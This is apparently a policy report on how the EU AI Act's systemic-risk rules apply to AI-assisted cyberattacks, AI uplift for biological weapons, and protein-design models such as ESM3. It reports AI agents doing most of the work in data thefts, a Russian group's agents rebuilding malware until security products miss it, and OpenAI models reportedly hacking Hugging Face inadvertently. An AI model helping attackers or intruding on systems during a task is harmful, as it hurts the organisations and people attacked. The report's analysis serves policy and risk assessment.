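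The misuse cases in that report's section on cyber operations also involved Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. Documented misuse therefore shows little about what attackers could do with models as strong as those in the latest tests.

### Attacking many victims at once

The need for skilled labour has always limited how many organisations one group can attack. Someone has to understand each new network, and people who can are scarce and expensive. If a model can do this work, the attacker can run many copies of it in parallel.

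Laboratory tests provide little evidence about how attacks would scale, because they usually test a model on one network at a time. The cost of the Zero Energy runs does provide some evidence. If a real intrusion cost close to $50 in computing, money would hardly limit the number of targets.

Real attacks provide better evidence. Anthropic disrupted several criminals whom it suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They broke into one software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another attack of this kind reached thousands of customer organisations. A different criminal tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one method with small changes.

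Attacks through suppliers are also the clearest example of harm that spreads at scale, which is one of the tests for systemic risk. Each of the 200 customers could have had excellent security of its own and still lost its data.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

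Cheap models are enough for these attacks, so under the specificity test, a frontier model provider can treat its own contribution as small even as the total number of attacks grows.

### What harm has followed?

One of the clearest European cases is an attack on the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in November 2026 that it had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" on 22 October. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and later restored most of them, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that this was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool.

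The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of the disruption came from the Commission's own precautions. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cited a POLITICO report that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified the tool as ARTEX, a publicly available hacking platform. The AI model the attackers used is not publicly known. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad theft of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. On this evidence, the attack was a serious nuisance but probably falls short of the large-scale, sophisticated attacks that the Code describes.

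Other victims lost more data. The suspected ShinyHunters criminals stole more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identification numbers and millions of payment card records. But counts of stolen records are a poor measure of financial or physical damage. ShinyHunters was also already known for large thefts, and Anthropic's account does not establish how much smaller this one would have been without Claude.

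AI can cause cyberattacks even when no criminal is involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

National figures do not yet show a surge in harm. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts in early November 2026 had not seen the exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both findings can be true, because attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Investigators may also miss the use of AI, or find it more often because they have started looking for it.

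### Weaknesses in cryptography

The Code's four routes are only examples, and in late 2026 AI opened another, involving cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. It protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates, and it relies on problems that computers should not be able to solve in a reasonable time.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

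A more worrying disclosure came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

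These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that uses the same method. A product's maker cannot repair them as it would an ordinary software flaw, and the only real remedy is to replace the method. Cryptographers have already developed replacements, called "post-quantum" standards, to resist future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. But replacing cryptography across a bank or a government usually takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the change in their own systems to the first half of 2027. An attacker can also copy encrypted data today and wait for a way to read it, so late replacement may not protect information that must stay secret for decades.

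This is why the companies departed from the usual practice of publishing a flaw once the product's maker has had time to fix it. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

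The argument for keeping the attacks secret is that publication would give them to everyone long before most organisations had replaced the vulnerable methods. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how urgent the problem is. According to a discussion of the July results in Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, if an attack recovers secret keys within hours, anyone can confirm it by running the code. For subtler attacks, a computer can check the proof, but experts still have to examine exactly what the proof establishes. Outsiders can do neither while the attacks are secret, so a European bank deciding how fast to act has to rely on the word of two companies and the US government.

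Weaknesses in the cryptography may not stay secret for long. Two companies found some independently, so others with comparable models are likely to as well. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. Their statement mentions no report to any European authority, although the same cryptography protects European networks.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

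Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, whether they want to exploit them or repair them. The Code lists the "offence-defence balance" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a signatory needs to judge whether its model will help attackers or defenders more.

Software makers have gained a great deal from AI models. According to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update by November 2026, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, because they can examine their own source code and restricted releases often give them the strongest models first.

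In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies argued in an open letter that this advantage is temporary. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their description of a "defenders' window", in which organisations could repair weaknesses that had built up for years. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the signatories expected it to last only months. Many of them sell AI or security products and would profit from urgent spending on defence, but the NCSC, which has no such interest, gives similar warnings.

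One of its senior officials, Dave Chismon, is more pessimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is plausible for a hospital, for example. An attacker can let an AI agent try thousands of things without caring whether some of them crash a server. The hospital cannot let an agent change its systems so freely, because a mistake could interrupt treatment. Somebody has to test and approve each repair and find a time to install it.

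AI can also undermine defences that used to slow attackers down. Security products detect known malware, which forces attackers to keep writing new versions. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The company concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond.

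The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how quickly organisations install patches. A patch protects only those who have installed it, and attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. If AI finds and fixes a thousand flaws but a water company installs updates once a year, the company could be in more danger than before. The balance also depends on how long defenders keep their head start, which shrinks as open-weight models catch up, and on whether the supply of flaws runs out. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, software should eventually become much safer, and the monthly number of patches for serious flaws should start to fall.

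The AI Security Institute planned in May to add active defences to its cyber ranges, which would show whether models that can break into a network without active defences can also break into one that has them. For now, large software makers seem to be benefiting from AI, while organisations with old systems and few security staff are probably worse off.

### Europe's critical infrastructure

Many organisations that are slow to repair their systems provide essential services. Hospitals, water suppliers and power companies often use equipment meant to last for decades, and they cannot easily switch it off for an update. The companies' open letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. In the UK, the NCSC's late-2026 announcement *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

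The documented attacks on European targets have mostly involved information. The Russian group concentrated on Ukraine and Europe, where its targets included ministries, embassies and defence companies. The activist took political data, and the attack on the Commission affected office systems. One case came closer to physical disruption. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported the claim but did not say that the criminals had used this control.

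The Cooling Tower result suggests that this could change, since Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts. Real plants differ from one another and may have staff who can intervene by hand, so moving from a simulated attack to a real one is harder than it is for an office network. But an attacker would need to succeed only once, and a power failure can spread to hospitals, transport and neighbouring countries.

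The EU's response so far depends partly on American companies. The European Commission's *Factsheet* on its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, published on 7 July 2026, promises to bring together member states, industry and EU bodies to protect against the vulnerabilities that advanced AI creates. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations and noted that Brussels was relying on negotiated access to US models such as Mythos. If defenders' main advantage is early access to the best models, those defending European infrastructure will have it only when the companies, and possibly the US government, agree to provide it.

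## How could AI models help someone make a biological weapon?

A biological weapon causes disease with a virus or living organism, or poisons people with a toxin that an organism produces. The Code covers such weapons under CBRN, the specified risk that also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition of this risk covers the design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of weapons or related materials. As with cyber offence, a model can add to the risk by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do.

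This definition is broader than the one for cyber offence. It does not require an attack to be large or sophisticated, although the Act's general tests for systemic risk still apply. It also includes accidents, so a signatory has to consider the risk that a careless researcher follows a model's bad advice and starts an outbreak.

A cyberattack consists almost entirely of computer work, which a model can do itself. But someone has to physically make a biological weapon, and failure at any stage can end the project. A model might therefore help a great deal with one stage without bringing the attacker any closer to a weapon.

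### From an idea to a weapon

The table groups the Code's six stages into four and describes them only in general terms.

| Stage | How a general-purpose model might help | What still limits an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Summarising research from several fields and comparing options | Judging which ideas would really work |
| Acquisition | Explaining what a project needs and organising it | Obtaining materials and equipment, and passing suppliers' checks |
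| Development | Explaining procedures and suggesting why an attempt failed | Manual skill, a working laboratory, and time for repeated failures |
| Release, distribution and use | Planning and logistics | Physical conditions, and the danger of discovery |

Specialised models trained on biological data may also help with design, whether or not the Act covers them.

Researchers can study planning and laboratory work with harmless stand-ins, but they cannot ask volunteers to buy dangerous materials or release a pathogen. Most of the public evidence is therefore about design and development. It mainly measures *uplift*, which is how much better a person can do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

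### Novices and experts

Arguments about AI and biological weapons often confuse two concerns. One is that a model could give people with little training the ability to make an existing weapon. The other is that it could let trained scientists do things they cannot do now, such as developing something new or working outside their own specialty.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for this kind of help, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A lack of rare experts now keeps well-resourced teams from developing new weapons of this kind, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace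 those experts.

There are far more novices than experts, but each novice is much less likely to succeed. Novices are also easier to study, since researchers can recruit a hundred and give half of them access to a model. Very few people have the skills relevant to CB-2, so the evidence on experts comes mostly from small exercises and from specialists' ratings of a model's advice.

The known cases of worrying use involve experts. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, as Gounder recounts in *Anthropic report* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked the scientists. "Could have supported" is a weak standard, because much legitimate research on diseases would meet it. Scientists' requests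 may also attract more attention than a novice's because they are more advanced.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help novices do hands-on biology. The randomised controlled trial took place in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had been very small, short or both. Active Site, which ran the trial, summarises it in plain language in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

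The 153 participants were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

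Participants then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. Each task came with a goal, but participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks, which included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed those three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

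**Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).** A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

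The more detailed results lean towards a small benefit:

- In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

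The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but it provides little evidence about whether they helped moderately.

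The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had to work alone and only during the sessions, over eight weeks, limits a determined attacker would not face. Inexperience is not an absolute barrier, since nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, and most of those nine had no AI.

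### Why good test scores did not carry over

The models helped less than expected from their scores on question-and-answer tests. The AI group had access to OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

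However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The gap is much smaller for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The multiplier is large partly because novices without AI got so little right. Accuracy with AI was only about 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study.

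Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that novices worsened the results by asking poor questions or overruling good answers. A model that depended less on its user's skill could therefore provide more uplift even if it were no better at biology.

Transcripts from the laboratory trial suggest that the models often gave novices wrong information, so lack of manual skill may not fully explain why the novices failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The reanalysis concentrated on the DNA task, the only one of the five at which the internet group succeeded more often.

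Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) finished, so a lack of hands-on skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

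If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, wrong advice seems to explain a good part of the low success rate, and developers can correct wrong advice more easily than they can teach a novice laboratory skills.

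### What the 2026 models can do

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to the risk from current models, although better advice in a transcript does not prove that a novice would succeed with it.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards provide more evidence, mostly about trained people. In April, Anthropic reported a trial with Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult, published procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

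| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The best plan still had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the model fell well short of that. The groups were small, and the newer Opus model did worse than the older one (under slightly different conditions), so modest differences between models may not mean much. Anthropic also stressed that even a perfect plan would be far from a successful experiment.

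Mythos Preview's successors came closer to the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That sounds close to Anthropic's April definition of CB-2, which covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged then that many models already gave significant help on a very literal reading, and said it would probably revise the wording. The September definition requires that a model be able to *replace* scarce experts, which is clearer but also harder to meet. Someone comparing the two system cards could easily miss that "below CB-2" no longer means quite the same thing.

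In September, biology experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found guessed figures, quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and plans that ignored practical obstacles until someone objected. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. This is a particular problem for novices, and it fits what happened in the 2025 trial.

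A defensive exercise in the same system card is more worrying. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their plans scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best plan by a non-specialist beat one of the specialists' plans on every measure. Five plans are far too few to support a firm conclusion, but if AI can help a biologist work on defence in an unfamiliar field, it could presumably help an attacker work in one too.

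The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 had improved again by November but was still below CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. GovAI found that other providers' results are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

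### Is information the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that most would-be attackers lack practical skill, materials, equipment and the judgement to see why an experiment failed, rather than information. A model can describe these things but cannot supply them. Papers, textbooks and videos were available long before chatbots, yet biological attacks have been rare. The main result of the 2025 trial supports the sceptics, even though the participants were given materials and equipment.

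If the sceptics are right, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models should again find little difference in how many novices finish. Written plans would keep improving, but novices with correct plans would keep failing at the hands-on steps. Serious misuse would come mainly from people who already had training.

The precautionary side disputes how hard the practical skills are. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, covers very different skills. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years, but basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest path to causing harm requires only basic skills.

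The trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But very few people completed all three core tasks, so being able to learn each technique doesn't mean someone can finish a project. If novices can learn the basic skills from videos, an AI model adds little to that part of the work. It would have to help by choosing methods and working out what went wrong. The models of 2025 often failed at these tasks, and newer ones have improved.

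If the precautionary view is right, a repeat of the trial would show a clear advantage for the AI group, and that advantage would grow with each generation of models. It should appear first in the DNA task, because bad advice caused so much of the failure there.

Even a large advantage in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Presumably they thought that other barriers, such as motive and materials, would still stop most people. These are opinions about an event with few precedents, and forecasters had already overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 trial.

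Still, a doubling would matter a great deal. An epidemic could kill millions of people, so a small increase in its probability can outweigh a large increase in ordinary crime. But on its own, this argument could also justify restricting textbooks or university courses, which surely help some people more than a chatbot does. The case for precaution therefore requires evidence that a particular model adds significantly to the help already available. For novices using 2026 models, that evidence is suggestive but indirect.

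The sceptics' argument is weaker for trained people. A biologist already has laboratory skills and often has access to equipment, so the main obstacle is more likely to be missing knowledge from a neighbouring field. Experts consistently say the newest models can help with this. The trial of 153 novices did not test that kind of help, so a provider that cited it as proof of low biological risk would be leaving out the people who need the least help.

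Anthropic has chosen caution without claiming to know which side is right. It said it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passes the novice threshold, but it applies that threshold's safeguards anyway. It also restricts some advanced biology abilities, although it judges the model to be below the expert threshold. If the sceptics are right, some legitimate researchers are losing useful help for little benefit, but a company can lift a restriction much more easily than anyone can stop an epidemic.

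## Does the law cover AI models built for biology?

The trials with novices and experts tested chat models, which learn mainly from human language and can explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner. Biologists also use biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design biological material. These models usually cannot explain anything, but they may be able to design a protein that does not exist in nature.

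Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A biological model may perform many tasks, but they are all in biology, which is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. This is debatable, and much of the debate has been about the ESM3 family of models.

### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale presented in 2024, works with sequence, shape and function together. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that users enter what they know about a protein and leave the rest blank. Someone might enter part of a sequence and keywords for the desired function, and ESM3 would return a complete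 sequence or a predicted three-dimensional structure.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a model trained on 2.78 billion proteins using methods similar to those behind chat models. According to The Decoder, in one demonstration ESM3 designed a new fluorescent protein with a sequence only 58% similar to that of the closest known one.

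ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, which EvolutionaryScale describes as "small but powerful and safe". The company offers the larger two only through an application programming interface (API), so customers send requests to its servers and cannot download the model.

### What design ability adds to the risk

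The main risk from chat models is that they could let more people attempt an attack. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that biological models could also make an attack worse, because someone might use them to design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. The same tools have great value for medicine. A model that predicts how easily a new virus will spread can guide vaccine developers, but it could also guide someone who wants to make a virus spread more easily.

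Researchers disagree about how much today's models add to this risk. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, which argued that biological tools were highly capable but unlikely to increase the real-world risk, and that there were few robust models of that risk.

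Part of this disagreement is about whether a tool has to be decisive to matter. Modest help at several stages could add up. As an invented example, suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps and has a 30% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all seven is about 1 in 4,600. If a model raised the chance to 45% at four of the steps, the overall chance would be about 1 in 900, five times as high, although none of the steps had become easy.

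The ratings do not show that ESM3 gives such help, because Qureshi and colleagues based them on the model's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. They also acknowledge that one of their seven steps combines all the practical obstacles, such as getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection.

A design from one of these models is only a prediction until somebody makes and tests it. Good data are scarce, particularly on pathogens, and running a downloaded model takes computing power and technical skill. In spring 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, described recent progress in biological tools as "steady, incremental", but found that AI coding agents had lowered the barriers to computational biology. That may matter more for misuse than better protein design, because people who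 could not run these models alone can now ask a chat model to do it.

The AI Act does cover the use of a chat model with a biological model. A signatory of the Code has to consider its model's access to tools and interactions with other AI models, so the developer of a chat model should test whether it can operate a biological model such as ESM3. The developer of the biological model may have no such duty.

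### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and have many possible uses in other products. Developers can easily build ESM3 into other products, since other software can use its predictions to rank or screen proteins.

Generality is harder to judge because the Act does not define it. Recital 98's rule of thumb of a billion parameters favours inclusion, since even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. But recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples. ESM3 can design new proteins, predict their structure, find a sequence to fit a given shape and identify a protein's likely function. Biologists and lawyers might well disagree about whether these are "distinct tasks" or variations on one task, because the answer depends on how narrowly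 a task is defined.

The Commission's guidelines resolve most of this ambiguity against biological models. Paragraph 17 sets an indicative criterion with two parts:

- the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train the model; and
- the model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

Hayes and colleagues report that the largest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly gave that figure for the smallest version, which affects their case. The smallest version has one seventieth of the parameters, so with the same amount of training data it would have needed about 1.5 × 10²² operations, well below the threshold. This is the version that anyone can download, and it probably fails the first part of the criterion however "language" is interpreted.

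The largest version meets the computing threshold, so its status depends on whether protein sequences count as a language. Hopkins argues that they could. The guidelines don't specify *human* language, and they mention "natural language" only in a non-exhaustive list of examples. Amino acids also combine into meaningful sequences, much as words do.

Qureshi and colleagues doubt this reading, and the guidelines' reasoning supports them. In paragraph 19, the Commission explains that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". People can't converse in amino acid sequences. The guidelines also exclude models that only play chess, although a chess game is a sequence of symbols with strict rules. If every such sequence counted as language, the criterion would exclude very little.

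Paragraph 20 offers a better route, because a model that fails the criterion still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Hopkins argues that ESM3's largest version qualifies because it stores a great deal of biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function. Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss this paragraph, so their conclusion that the guidelines offer "no clear regulatory pathway" is a little too pessimistic. But the Commission would still have to accept that breadth within one science is enough, and the guidelines' other examples are discouraging. Even a model that generates speech does not count as general-purpose if it can only produce song lyrics.

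Hopkins also points out that users can chain biological models together, using one to produce a design and another to predict its effects. Chaining makes narrow models more dangerous, but it is a weaker argument about how to classify them, because the Act classifies models individually and almost any narrow program becomes more versatile when combined with others.

### The separate test for systemic risk

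Training the largest ESM3 model took about a tenth of the computing that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. So even if it counts as general-purpose, Article 55 would apply only if the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b).

Some parts of the Act suggest that biological models could be designated as posing systemic risk. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and the designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That seems right, though the Annex XIII entry would still make sense if it referred only to chat models that can read DNA.

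It is harder to decide how to compare ESM3 with the most advanced general-purpose models, which set the standard for high-impact capabilities. ESM3 may be better than a leading chat model at designing proteins, but it cannot write a letter or repair software. It would fall short of the standard in a comparison of overall ability, but might meet it if only the dangerous ability were compared. The narrower comparison fits the purpose of Article 55 better, but the Commission would have to justify it.

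Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. They recommend that the Commission change this by designating the model, revising its guidelines, or both, which would not require new legislation. Hopkins would prefer general guidance on biological models to decisions on individual ones, because individual decisions would miss any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention.

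A third remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would remove the argument about language, but the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left the article unchanged.

### The case for leaving biological models out

Many biological models come from university groups, which publish their code, data and parameters so that others can check and build on the work. Article 55 could discourage them from publishing. Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. This answers the concern about academic science, but the exemption weakens the case for applying the Act to biological models, because it would leave university models unregulated and an attacker can misuse a downloaded university model as easily as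 a company's.

Small developers would also struggle with the work. In the NTI report *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) found that many lack the biosecurity expertise and money for a full risk assessment. Even a simple registration system can be hard to maintain where staff change often. The Code was drafted with a handful of large companies in mind, and a laboratory with six researchers could hardly produce the same reports.

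It is also unclear what such a laboratory should test for. A chat model's developer can measure whether novices do better with the model's help. The developer of a biological model can check its predictions on harmless proteins, but confirming that the model can design something dangerous might require making it.

Generality is also a poor guide to danger in biology. Carter and Butchello sort biological tools into four risk levels. Their low-risk example is a broad model trained on many kinds of protein, without experimental testing, and their high-risk example is a specialised model trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. The AI Act's test is more likely to cover the first model than the second. ESM3 might rank above low risk because its developers tested a new design in the laboratory, but the Act's test still doesn't match the risk levels. A law aimed at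 biological misuse would do better to start from what a model can do with pathogens than from how general it is.

### Managed access

Carter and Butchello propose matching access to risk. At the lowest of four risk levels, anyone could use a tool through an API or receive the full model. At the other three levels, API users would face lighter checks than people who receive the full model.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
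|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or DNA model without experimental testing | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

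An institutional email address might be enough at level 2. At level 3, the developer might also check a passport and look for scientific publications. At level 4, it would verify the project itself, for example by checking grant documents or asking one of the applicant's colleagues.

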